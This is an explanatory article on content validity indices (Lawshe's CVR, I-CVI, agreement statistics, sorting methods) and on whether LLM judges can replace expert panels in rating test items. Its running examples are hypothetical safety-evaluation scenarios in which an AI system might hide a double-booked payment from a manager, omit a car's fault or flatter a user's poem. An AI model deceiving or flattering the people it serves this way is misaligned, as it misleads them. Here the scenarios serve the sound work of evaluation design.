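# Using LLM judges in place of human experts in content validity ratios

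## Content validity, expert panels and LLM judges

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items are relevant to the attribute it is meant to measure and together cover it. Developers usually examine it before anyone takes the test. They ask a panel of experts to rate each item, then summarize the ratings with an index such as the content validity ratio (CVR), which expresses how far the share of experts who call an item essential exceeds one half. They rewrite or drop items that score low. Some researchers now use large language models (LLMs) to do some or all of the rating. Most of them work on psychological, educational and survey items, and a few on tests of AI systems. Whether a model's rating can replace an expert's depends on what the expert's rating establishes.

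### Items and constructs

An item is one question, statement, task or scenario in a test. A personality questionnaire might contain the item "I start conversations with strangers", which people answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A safety evaluation of an AI system might contain a scenario in which the system keeps a company's accounts and has booked a payment twice, and a manager who has not noticed asks whether the books are in order. The developer uses the scenario to learn about the system's tendency to deceive, just as the personality researcher uses the questionnaire item to learn about extraversion. Psychometricians call such an attribute a construct. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) quotes a 1955 description of a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In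 a safety evaluation the attribute belongs to a model, but it is still inferred from answers.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond define content validity as the fit between a test's content and its purposes, so an item can have content validity only for a particular purpose. The bookkeeping scenario may suit a test of deception but be useless in a test of arithmetic. Some theorists reject the term because they hold that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of a test's content. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference document of three American professional bodies, therefore uses the phrase "validity evidence based on test content". Sireci and Faulkner-Bond keep the older term because practitioners understand it, and most studies of LLM judges also use it.

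### Relevance, coverage and the evidence from answers

Relevance is whether a single item belongs in the test. The bookkeeping scenario is relevant to deception only if the model can tell that it booked the payment twice. If it cannot, a false "yes" is a mistake and the item measures bookkeeping. Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues (2018) give a similar example from questionnaires in *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures*. The statement "I have energy" might belong in a fatigue questionnaire as a positively worded item, or it might measure vitality, which is slightly different.

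Coverage is whether the set of items as a whole leaves anything out. Thirty scenarios in which a model can tell a direct lie may all be relevant to deception and still leave out misleading by omission. Terwee and colleagues, who put their proposals to 159 specialists in repeated rounds of voting, treat coverage ("comprehensiveness") as a separate requirement from relevance and from whether respondents understand the items. *The Practical and Social Functioning (PSF) scale*, which describes an instrument for people with serious mental illness, reports that the items are relevant and comprehensible but that their coverage is doubtful, because none of them asks about the use of the internet and social media.

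No item-by-item index can show whether a test covers all the content it should, because panelists vote only on the items they are given. A panel can approve every item on a test that omits a large part of the content, and a model that reproduces the panel's votes exactly won't reveal the omission either. Developers have to ask about coverage separately, usually through open comments.

Content is also only one of five sources of validity evidence in the *Standards*. The others are the way test takers arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Good statistics on the answers do not make up for wrong content, because, as Terwee and colleagues point out, one can measure the wrong construct very reliably. A panel's approval does not guarantee good statistics either. *Development and Validation of a Faculty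 Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)* (Song, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports average approval of .95 for the relevance of its questionnaire's items. The team then tested whether the answers of 269 people grouped as the theory predicted. On a common index of fit, where .90 is the usual minimum, the 39 items reached .84 for one half of the theory and .77 for the other. The team cut the questionnaire to 23 items, starting with those whose answers were only weakly related to the intended factor, and the two figures rose to .93 and .88. The experts may still have been right about relevance, because they had judged the items' wording against a definition, which is different from predicting how respondents would answer.

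### How an expert panel works

Developing a scale starts with defining the construct. Song and colleagues divided AI literacy into three kinds and faculty work into four areas, then borrowed, adapted or wrote 43 items to fill the resulting twelve-cell grid. The expert panel also needs the definition, because experts who lack it will rate each item against their own idea of the construct. In *Measuring the Impact of Social Media on Young People's Mental Health*, six psychologists received the items along with the definition, the purpose of the measurement and the target population.

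Experts may then rate, on a scale, how relevant each item is to the category that the developers assigned to it. Alternatively, in a matching task, which Sireci and Faulkner-Bond also describe, they see the item without its category and choose the category themselves. Matching is a harder test of an item because experts cannot simply accept a plausible label, but it does not show how well the item measures its target.

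Song and colleagues interviewed four experts by video, who had earned their doctorates 3 to 18 years earlier. The experts first saw the items on the shared screen during the interview, partly to keep them from consulting AI tools. They scored each item's clarity, relevance and necessity from 1 to 3 and suggested changes. For clarity and relevance, the team counted a 2, "needs minor revision", as approval, which raises approval rates. The team eliminated 13 items with approval below .70, split others that contained two ideas, and ended up with 39 items.

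An item may be removed even when most raters approve it. In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) removed an item about a doctor's honesty that 97% of raters had approved in one round and 94% in the next. Four of seven human experts had noticed that it repeated an item about transparency.

"Expert" can be defined loosely in content validity studies. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) required one peer-reviewed publication on value alignment or on scale development, and recruited seven unpaid experts through the researchers' own professional network. On a five-point scale, two of the seven did not rate themselves as experts in either field. When a model is compared with a panel like this, the panel's faults affect the comparison.

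Even panels of this kind are hard to fill. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten experts, while *An Arabic Sedentary Behaviors Questionnaire (ASBQ)* cites a range of six to ten. Its developers approached twelve experts, two of whom didn't finish for lack of time. Song and colleagues used only four. Boone and colleagues needed two weeks to collect ratings from three people, but got ratings from their models within two hours. Models save that time only if they replace the human raters. Boone and colleagues used both, and their two rounds took four weeks.

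### How researchers build a panel out of models

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to rate or classify something, here a test item. In the simplest arrangement, the model gets the same document as the human experts, plus an instruction. Song and colleagues had four experts, but earlier studies had often used five, so they added ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking as a fifth rater. They told it that it was an expert in AI in education with experience as a faculty member, asked for feedback on clarity, relevance and necessity, and entered its scores alongside the experts'. They then used the critical value for a panel of five, which is the lowest CVR at which an item stays in the test.

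Telling a model to play an expert gives it a persona, and using several personas is one way to get more raters. Boone and colleagues wrote five for a questionnaire on families' trust in doctors, including a pediatric surgeon, a qualitative researcher and the parent of an emergency patient. They gave each persona to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which made fifteen "synthetic experts". For the physicians' questionnaire, they used three personas and left out the parents, arguing that a model playing a parent could not supply the lived experience the task required. A persona changes only the instructions a model receives, and Boone and colleagues suspect that their synthetic experts varied so little because they shared an underlying model.

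Another way to get varied ratings is to run the same prompt repeatedly, because an LLM draws each word from a set of probable ones and can rate an item differently each time. Researchers disagree about how to count these runs. Boone and colleagues ran every persona twice and averaged the results, treating the two runs as repeated measurements of one rater. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* queried eleven models repeatedly and treated each model as a whole panel, with every query as one judgment. The choice matters because the CVR that an item needs falls as the panel grows. If each run counts as a panel member, researchers can lower that threshold by adding runs, which cost almost nothing.

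### Writing items, rating items and grading responses

Models now do several jobs in test development, including rating items. *Mini-review* (Stanton, 2026), a survey of AI in scale development, also covers models that write items and models that score people's answers. Scoring answers, or response grading, is easy to confuse with item rating because researchers use the term "LLM judge" for both. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, for instance, humans and GPT models rated simulated conversations between clinicians and patients on statements such as "The virtual patient's responses were humanlike." These statements were the items, and the raters used them to grade the conversations without evaluating the items themselves.

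An LLM that grades answers sees the answer and usually a rubric, while one that rates test items sees only the question and a definition of what the test should measure, and must anticipate how different test takers will interpret the question. Good results in grading are therefore weak evidence that an LLM can rate items well. In AI safety, one model may write a bookkeeping scenario, another may rate its relevance, a third may take the test and a fourth may grade the reply.

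### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare an LLM judge with a reference panel by computing percent agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. A well-known weakness of this measure is that it can be high even when the judge fails to identify any bad items. If experts approve 45 of 50 items and a judge approves all 50, they agree on 90% of them, although the judge missed all 5 that the experts rejected and could have produced its ratings without reading the items.

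Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them approves:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters approve shares p₁ and p₂ of the items, then p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* shows. In the example, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 1, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

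Three statistics related to kappa appear in the literature on LLM judges. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters and computes chance agreement from their pooled approval rate. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings and can treat ratings of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 3 and 4. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives the general formula for this term, which with two categories is 2π(1 − π), where π is the raters' average approval rate. The term shrinks as approval becomes nearly universal, whereas kappa's grows.

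The difference is large when most items get the same verdict. The table adds a second judge to the example. Judge B rejects eight items, including four of the five that the experts reject, so it also agrees with the experts on 45 of the 50 items.

| Statistic | Judge A (approves all 50) | Judge B (rejects 8, of which 4 rightly) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.56 |
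| Fleiss' kappa | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the judge that approved everything than for the judge that found four of the five bad items. Statisticians who favour AC1 worry instead that raters who agree on nearly every case can get a low kappa when most cases fall into one category, a "paradox" described in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017). In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% or more of their diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder; one pair's kappa was .565 and its AC1 .757. That paper treats AC1's closeness to percent agreement as an advantage, but it is a drawback when screening items, because the purpose is to find the few bad ones.

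Verbal labels add to the confusion. A popular scale calls a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its creators admitted that these cut-offs were arbitrary. The clinicians' paper also applies the labels to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this inappropriate because kappa and AC1 values are not comparable.

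Agreement within a panel is also different from agreement between panels. Boone and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa within the human panel and within the synthetic panel, but only percent agreement between the two. In their second round, the synthetic panel has a kappa of 1.00 on both parts of the physicians' questionnaire, which means that the synthetic experts agreed with one another. That value is a convention, because they approved all 18 items, which makes observed and expected agreement both 1 and kappa zero divided by zero. Agreement with the human panel was 100%, so the humans had also approved all 18 items, and the round could not show whether the models would approve an item that the humans rejected.

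## How the content validity ratio and related indices are calculated

The content validity ratio comes from employment testing. By the early 1970s civil rights legislation and a few court cases had made the content of American hiring tests a legal matter. The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe feared that courts would decide what counted as good evidence if psychologists could not agree on it, as Wilson, Pan and Schumsky recount in *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio* (2012). In 1975 he published a simple procedure. Each expert on a panel puts every item into one of three categories: "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". The ratio is

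CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n_e is the number who vote "essential". Carrying out the division gives 2n_e/N − 1, or 2p − 1, where p is the share of "essential" votes. If nine of ten experts call an item essential, p is 0.9 and the CVR is 0.8. The ratio carries the same information as the plain percentage. Lawshe preferred it because the sign shows at once whether a majority voted for the item.

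The formula treats "useful" and "not necessary" ratings the same. An item that six experts call essential and four call useful has the same CVR as one that six call essential and four call not necessary. The word "essential" also suits some tests better than others. For a hiring test, an expert can ask whether anyone could do the job without the skill being tested. But a questionnaire on extraversion may contain a dozen nearly interchangeable items, and an expert could fairly call them all useful but none essential.

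### Critical values

A majority can arise by luck, so Lawshe printed a table of critical values for different panel sizes. His colleague Lowell Schipper had computed it. The reasoning starts from a panel whose members vote independently, each with a probability of one half of saying "essential". The probability that at least k of N raters do so is

P(X ≥ k) = [C(N,k) + C(N,k+1) + … + C(N,N)] / 2^N

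where C(N,k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of N. The critical number of votes is the smallest k for which this probability is 5% or less.

Ten raters can vote in 1,024 equally likely ways. All ten say "essential" in one of them and exactly nine do in ten of them, so the probability of nine or more "essential" votes is 11/1,024, about 1.1%, and an item with nine or more passes. Exactly eight say "essential" in another 45, so the probability of eight or more is 56/1,024, about 5.5%, and an item with eight fails. The critical CVR for ten raters is therefore 0.80.

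With four raters, even a unanimous vote has a 1/16 (6.25%) probability of occurring by chance, which is above the 5% cutoff, so no item can pass. Five is the smallest workable panel, and an item passes only if all five raters agree (1/32, or 3.1%). Song and colleagues added ChatGPT to a panel of four human experts. By the binomial calculation, the four humans could not have passed any item on their own, and no item could pass the panel of five without ChatGPT's vote.

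When an item passes, there are grounds to reject the hypothesis that only half of such raters would call it essential. Rejecting that hypothesis is weak evidence that an item is essential if the raters approve nearly everything. Suppose ten raters each approve 90% of all items without reading them. Any given item then has a 74% chance of getting the nine or more votes it needs to pass. The test also assumes that raters err independently, which copies of one model do not.

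### The dispute over Lawshe's table

Lawshe never explained how Schipper had computed the table, and apparently nobody asked either man before they died, Schipper in 1984 and Lawshe in 1999. Wilson and colleagues objected that the table covered only some panel sizes and a single error level, that its statistical basis was unknown, and that it seemed to contain a mistake. Critical values should fall as a panel grows, but Lawshe's rose from 0.75 for eight raters to 0.78 for nine. They suspected that someone had miscalculated or that a typesetter had swapped two lines. They also found that the values fitted best if Schipper had used a two-sided test, splitting the 5% between unusually high and unusually low votes. If so, Lawshe was wrong to describe it as a one-sided 5% test, and his table was too strict. They published a replacement based on a smooth normal curve, in which the critical CVR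 for a one-sided 5% test with N raters is 1.645/√N.

Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, reproduced the original table and rejected most of this. For panels of fewer than ten raters, Schipper's values match the exact binomial calculation. For panels of ten or more, they match a normal curve with a continuity correction, a standard adjustment for approximating whole votes with a smooth curve. The correction changes the formula to (1.645√N + 1)/N, which gives 0.62 for ten raters, the value Lawshe printed. The only discrepancy is 0.01 at thirteen raters, so Lawshe had described the test correctly.

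Ayre and Scally also explain why the replacement went wrong. Wilson and colleagues left out the continuity correction and misread a spreadsheet function when they checked the exact values. For fifteen raters, the function returns 11, which means that chance produces 11 or fewer votes at least 95% of the time. An item therefore needs 12 votes to pass, but Wilson and colleagues used 11. Their threshold is one vote too low for every panel size from five to forty.

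| Raters | Votes needed | Exact critical CVR | Lawshe (1975) | Wilson and colleagues, one-sided 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The rise in the critical CVR from eight to nine raters is correct. Panels of eight, nine and ten all allow one dissenter, so the required proportion of agreement increases from 7/8 to 8/9 to 9/10. A panel of eleven allows two dissenters, and the critical CVR drops to 0.64. Lawshe's table shows only one such rise because its values follow a smooth curve from ten raters on. The exact values continue to rise and fall as panels grow. For example, ten votes are enough in a panel of twelve or thirteen, but a panel of fourteen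 needs eleven.

With ten raters, Lawshe's 0.62 and the exact 0.80 lead to the same decision, since no vote can produce a CVR between 0.60 and 0.80. Ayre and Scally conclude that tests built with the original table remain sound. The replacement table does change decisions. With nine raters, it passes an item that has seven votes (a CVR of 0.56), although chance alone produces seven or more votes 9% of the time. Ayre and Scally advise against using it. The confusion persists, however. *Content Validity Indices for Instrument Development*, Alqahtani's (2026) manual for an R package, describes the exact binomial method but credits it to Wilson and colleagues. An example in the manual gives a critical value of 0.25 for forty raters, which is one vote lower than the exact value of 0.30.

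Another objection is that the test assumes a rater picking at random would say "essential" half the time, when a random choice among three categories would give "essential" only a third of the time. Wilson and colleagues tried one third, but the results fit Lawshe's table poorly. Using one third would also make the test easier, since seven votes out of ten would pass. The best defence of one half is that Lawshe wanted evidence of a majority. Seven votes out of ten are good evidence that raters aren't picking at random among three categories, but weaker evidence that most experts consider the item essential.

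Researchers who struggle to recruit experts have also looked for methods that work with only four. Romero Jeldres, Díaz Costa and Faouzi Nadim (2023), in *A review of Lawshe's method for calculating content validity*, discuss a chi-square test that accepts a 10% error rate, which they consider unjustified, and a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, updates on the votes, and keeps the item if the probability that p is one half or less falls below 5%. If all four experts vote "essential", that probability is 3.1% and the item passes. The calculation is the same as a binomial test with one imaginary extra rater who votes "essential". Four experts are therefore enough because the method assumes something in the item's favour, even though their votes contain no more evidence than before.

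Romero Jeldres and colleagues also criticize Lawshe's content validity index (CVI), which summarizes a whole test as the mean CVR of the items that passed. If four items score 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4 in a panel of ten, two pass and the index is 0.9, while the mean of all four is 0.4. Removing the failed items always raises the mean. Lawshe's index describes the finished test, while the mean of all items describes the draft, so a report needs to specify which mean it uses. Statistics By Jim, a teaching website, defines the index as the mean of all items without mentioning the difference. Neither mean justifies keeping a particular item, since high scores on other items can offset a low one.

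### I-CVI, S-CVI and the adjustment for chance

In nursing and health research, the "content validity index" is usually based on relevance ratings instead. Experts rate each item from 1 ("not relevant") to 4 ("highly relevant"), and the item-level index (I-CVI) is the share who choose 3 or 4. If the same share of experts, p, rated an item "essential" as rated it relevant, the I-CVI would be p and the CVR would be 2p − 1. The two scales are easy to mix up. For example, Romero Jeldres and colleagues list 0.78, a common cut-off for the I-CVI, among proposed critical values for the CVR, although an I-CVI of 0.78 would correspond to a CVR of 0.56.

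That cut-off comes from Polit, Beck and Owen's *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007), which applies it to panels of three or more. An older rule, which Alqahtani repeats, requires unanimity from panels of fewer than six. The two rules differ only for panels of five. Agreement by three of four raters gives only 0.75, so panels of three and four must be unanimous under both rules.

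The I-CVI cut-off stays at 0.78 whatever the panel size, while the critical CVR falls as raters are added. The I-CVI is therefore more lenient in small panels and stricter in large ones. If five of six raters vote for an item, its I-CVI is 0.83 and it passes, although chance alone produces five or more votes 11% of the time and Lawshe's method would require all six. With forty raters, an item needs 32 votes to meet the I-CVI cut-off but only 26 to reach the critical CVR.

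Polit, Beck and Owen regard the lack of a correction for chance as a weakness of the I-CVI, and they propose a modified kappa:

κ* = (I-CVI − P_c) / (1 − P_c), with P_c = C(N,A) / 2^N

Here A is the number of raters who call the item relevant, and P_c is the probability that exactly A of N raters would do so if each decided by coin toss. If five of six raters call the item relevant, P_c is 6/64, or 0.094, and the adjusted value is (0.833 − 0.094)/(1 − 0.094), about 0.82. The usual labels are "excellent" above 0.74, "good" from 0.60 and "fair" from 0.40.

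Adjusting for chance does much less here than it does in studies of agreement. It lowers the I-CVI by 0.02 in this example and by 0.001 when nine of ten raters approve an item. If all the raters approve, κ* is exactly 1, even with only two raters. Unlike Cohen's kappa, κ* assumes that every rater has an approval rate of one half, so a panel that approves everything without reading gets a κ* of 1 on every item.

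The S-CVI/Ave is the average of the I-CVIs across the whole test, and the usual standard for it is 0.90. A stricter version, the S-CVI/UA, is the share of items that every rater calls relevant. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, worked backwards from published studies and found that nurse researchers were using both versions, often without saying which. The two can give very different results. If ten raters each independently have a 0.95 probability of calling any given item relevant, the expected S-CVI/Ave is 0.95 but the expected S-CVI/UA is 0.60. With three raters, the expected S-CVI/UA is 0.86.

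Aiken's V uses the whole rating scale where the I-CVI splits it in two:

V = (mean rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

On a four-point scale, a mean rating of 3.4 gives V = (3.4 − 1)/3 = 0.80. A common cut-off is 0.70. If every rater chooses 3, the I-CVI is a perfect 1.00, but V is 0.67 and the item fails. V therefore separates moderate from strong approval where the I-CVI does not, but it cannot distinguish a panel that agrees on a middling rating from one split between the extremes.

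### Correspondence to one definition and distinctness from others

All of these indices assess an item against a single construct, but an item that fits its intended construct can fit a neighbouring one even better. *Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, 2019) revived two methods that test for this by showing judges the definitions of the intended construct and of related, or "orbiting", constructs.

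The sorting method, which Anderson and Gerbing introduced in 1991, is a matching task with the definitions as categories. It yields two indices:

p_sa = n_c / N

c_sv = (n_c − n_o) / N

N is the number of judges, n_c is the number who choose the intended definition, and n_o is the number who choose the most common alternative. The index p_sa measures how well an item corresponds to its intended definition, while c_sv measures how distinct it is from other definitions and is negative when n_o is greater than n_c.

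In Hinkin and Tracey's (1999) rating method, judges rate how well each item fits every definition. Colquitt and colleagues turned these ratings into two indices. Correspondence, htc, is the mean rating on the intended definition divided by the number of points on the scale. Distinctness, htd, is the average difference between the ratings on the intended definition and those on the other, "orbiting" definitions, divided by the number of points minus one. If a scale's items average 5.8 out of 7 on their own definition and 3.6 and 4.2 on two others, htc is 5.8/7 = 0.83. The differences are 2.2 and 1.6, which average 1.9, so htd is 1.9/6 = 0.32.

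To find out which values are normal, Colquitt and colleagues ran both methods on all 112 new scales published in four leading management and psychology journals from 2010 to 2016. They recruited 6,240 employed Americans online and kept the data from 5,150. The average scale had a p_sa of 0.79 and a c_sv of 0.57, but one had a c_sv of −0.52, which means that most judges assigned its items to a different construct. Of the 56 articles behind these scales, 33 reported no content validation. Scales from the other 23 scored no better on any of the four indices. Scales from the seven articles that used Hinkin and Tracey's method scored higher on three of them, which is modest evidence that the method matters more than simply having a panel.

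The resulting guidelines call a c_sv of 0.51 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "strong", and present each label as covering a fifth of the 112 scales. The bands cannot be true fifths, because the lowest band for htc covers 0.59 and below, where no scale scored, and the median of 0.88 falls in the band for the 60th to 79th percentile. A "strong" scale may therefore be an average one. The labels also depend on how highly answers to the scale correlate with answers to the orbiting scales. A c_sv of 0.70 is "moderate" if the correlation is weak and "very strong" if it is high, because similar constructs are harder to tell apart. Developers could inflate the result by choosing orbiting scales for dissimilar constructs, so Colquitt and colleagues advise using well-established constructs that concern the same person or group as the new scale and are not causes, effects or parts of what it measures.

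Both methods call for lay judges, whereas Lawshe wanted experts. Judges must compare an item's wording with a definition, and Colquitt and colleagues worry that a specialist would skip the comparison. A doctoral student might recognize "I adequately complete assigned duties" from a famous scale and sort it from memory. A language model could do the same if the scale was in its training data. Colquitt and colleagues consider experts the better choice for tests that need technical knowledge and for legal disputes in which a jury may trust experts more.

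In *Measuring AI Leadership*, Akben and Coyne (2026) applied these indices to a questionnaire with 36 narrow scales on how managers lead people who work with AI. They had 199 panel records, which they note is not a verified count of different people.

### Four items under every index

The following invented example shows where the indices part ways. A developer wants to measure an AI system's tendency to deceive and has four scenarios:

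- Accounts: the bookkeeping scenario, with a system that knows about the double payment.
- Poker: the system plays cards and can bluff.
- Used car: the system describes a car for sale and can leave out a fault it knows about.
- Poem: the system has privately rated a user's poem as poor, and the user asks what it thinks.

Ten experts vote on whether each item is essential, for the CVR, and rate its relevance from 1 to 4, for the I-CVI, because the two indices need different response scales. The accounts item gets nine essential votes and relevance ratings of eight 4s and two 3s. The poker item gets four essential votes and ten 3s, the used-car item gets eight essential votes, eight 4s and two 1s, and the poem item gets nine essential votes, nine 4s and one 2. Twenty lay judges then match each item to the definition of deception, flattery or honest error, and rate how well it fits each of the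 three on a seven-point scale.

| Index (cut-off) | Accounts | Poker | Used car | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVR (0.80) | 0.80 | −0.20, fails | 0.60, fails | 0.80 |
| I-CVI (0.78) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Modified kappa (above 0.74) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Aiken's V (0.70) | 0.93 | 0.67, fails | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Judges choosing deception / top rival | 19 / 1 | 18 / 1 | 18 / 2 | 9 / 11 |
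| p_sa (0.72) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45, fails |
| c_sv (0.51) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.10, fails |
| Mean ratings: deception / flattery / error | 6.4 / 3.0 / 2.6 | 6.0 / 3.0 / 3.2 | 6.2 / 3.2 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.4 / 1.8 |
| htc (0.84) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| htd (0.18) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The cut-offs in the last rows are the lower limits of "moderate" in the guidelines. Colquitt and colleagues derived those guidelines for whole scales, so the cut-offs are only a rough guide for single items.

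The S-CVI/Ave of the four items is 0.93, above the usual standard, but only the accounts item passes every test. The experts all find the poker item somewhat relevant, but few find it essential, since bluffing is part of the game. The I-CVI doesn't show this because it counts a rating of 3 as full approval. The experts split on the used-car item, with eight strongly in favor and two firmly against. It fails the CVR by one vote and passes every other test.

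The poem item looks excellent if judges are asked only about deception, since praising a bad poem means saying something false. But most judges see it first as flattery. Sorting exposes this overlap by making them choose one definition, whereas the rating method lets them rate the item highly on both. The item still gets a respectable htd, because htd averages over the neighbouring constructs and hardly anyone mistakes the scenario for honest error. Low ratings on a distant construct can therefore mask overlap with a close one in htd, but not in c_sv, which uses only the strongest rival.

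### What the indices leave out

None of these indices detects missing content. To check for it, Colquitt and colleagues suggest showing judges the definition with the complete set of items, asking them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the items cover the definition, and inviting them to propose more. They would use experts as judges for this task, because experts know what could be missing.

Coverage ratings and all the indices above depend on how well the construct is defined. In the used-car item, for example, whether leaving out a known fault counts as deception depends on the developer's definition. If the definition doesn't address omissions, the two opponents may have found a gap in it rather than a fault in the item. Colquitt and colleagues give a real example from research on the relationship between leaders and followers. One published definition refers to how "developmentally mature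 and effective" the relationship is, and another to mutual respect, trust and obligation. Judges can check items against each of those three qualities, but the first definition is so vague that a panel may approve almost any item.

Calculating the indices also assumes that the raters are competent. Ten novices who all vote "essential" produce the same CVR of 1.00 as ten specialists, and it is disputed whether a model's votes should be interpreted in the same way as specialists' votes. Even a well-chosen human panel has uneven knowledge. Taghiparast, Mahmoudian and colleagues assembled ten experts for *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale* (2026), including three specialists in psychometrics, two in medical education and learning technology, and two in medical ethics. The original questionnaire includes questions about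 confidence in programming, and an ethicist's vote on those questions counts as much in a CVR or an I-CVI as a programming teacher's.

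## When agreement with experts is evidence of validity, and how to test for it

If an LLM judge reproduces an expert panel's ratings exactly, its ratings provide the same evidence about the items as the panel's. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how strong that evidence is, mostly when discussing hiring tests.

### What expert ratings show

In a 1977 article, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion called content validity the source of his discontent. He argued that validity concerns the conclusions people draw from scores, and a panel that compares items with a definition has not seen any scores. Its ratings show only that the developers built the test sensibly. Guion would accept a test on its content alone only under strict conditions, including that everyone accepts the meaning of the behaviour being tested and that qualified judges agree the test samples that behaviour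 well. A typing test for typists comes close to meeting these conditions, but tests of extraversion and deception do not, because researchers have to infer both from behaviour.

Murphy (2009), in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things*, objected on empirical grounds that how closely a hiring test's content matches the job has little bearing on how well the test predicts performance. One reason is that scores on selection tests tend to correlate positively with one another. Suppose a blueprint-reading test correlates 0.5 with machinists' performance, and an arithmetic test correlates 0.8 with the blueprint test. If the arithmetic test is related to performance only through what it shares with the blueprint test, it will still correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with performance. Experts would rate the arithmetic test much less relevant, but it predicts performance almost as well. Murphy grants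 that comparing a test with the job makes the test more acceptable, easier to defend in court and more transparent, but denies that it makes the test more valid.

Twelve commentaries followed. In *“Content” Still Belongs With “Validity”* (2009), Richard Tonowski accepts the point about prediction but disputes the conclusion, arguing that some testing strategies depend on telling tests apart by their content, and that content matters for what a test measures, which is a broader question than what it predicts. Murphy replied in *Is Content-Related Evidence Useful in Validating Selection Tests?* that "content validity" means many different things inside and outside industrial psychology. Stephen Sireci had already defended the term in 1998, arguing that nobody can justify using a test whose content is wrong for its purpose. The *Standards* take a middle position, treating content as one of five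 sources of evidence.

Murphy's objection is strongest for tests meant to predict an outcome, but many tests have other purposes. A developer who reports that an AI system deceived its user in 12 of 100 scenarios is describing what happened in those scenarios, and the description is wrong if 30 of them actually tested bookkeeping. It would still be wrong if another test gave the same figure. Expert ratings bear directly on this kind of claim. They don't show whether the system will deceive anyone outside the test, and Guion and Murphy are right that someone has to look at scores to find that out.

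### From the experts' ratings to the model's

Replacing the experts with a model adds another inference. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines this inference using measurement theory, the branch of social science that deals with how researchers get from a concept to a definition, then to a scoring procedure, and finally to scores. Random errors in these steps make scores unreliable, and systematic errors make them invalid. The paper considers seven aspects of validity and finds that early research on LLM judges mostly checked one of them, convergent validity, by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human scores.

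Correlation with an existing measure is good evidence of validity only if the existing measure is valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that the human ratings are valid. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and criteria that were defined inconsistently or, often, not at all. They also cite evidence that correlations between LLM judges and humans can look artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain.

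Chehbouni and colleagues also question the assumptions that LLMs are capable evaluators, that they scale and that they are cheap. Models often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their explanations sound plausible, but the studies that praised them never tested whether they reflected how the model reached its rating. On scale, Chehbouni and colleagues worry that related models now write the data, train on it and judge the results. On cost, they point to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that researchers once welcomed as cheap and scalable, but whose data got worse over the years.

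This position paper rests on a selective review of well-known work, nearly all of it on response grading. Its main argument still applies to item rating, with the qualification that poor human ratings remove the evidence that a judge is good without showing that it is bad.

### Conditions for a match to count

An LLM judge's agreement with experts supports an item's validity only if the panel, the task and the pool of items meet several conditions. Any of these conditions can fail even when agreement is very high.

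The panel has to know the facts on which its verdict depends. Suppose the system in the bookkeeping scenario receives only the last page of the ledger, which doesn't show that it booked the payment twice. Experts on deception who don't know that the system received only this page will approve the scenario, and so will a model that reads the same description, even though the item measures bookkeeping rather than deception. Agreement among the experts doesn't guard against this error, because they all lack the same fact.

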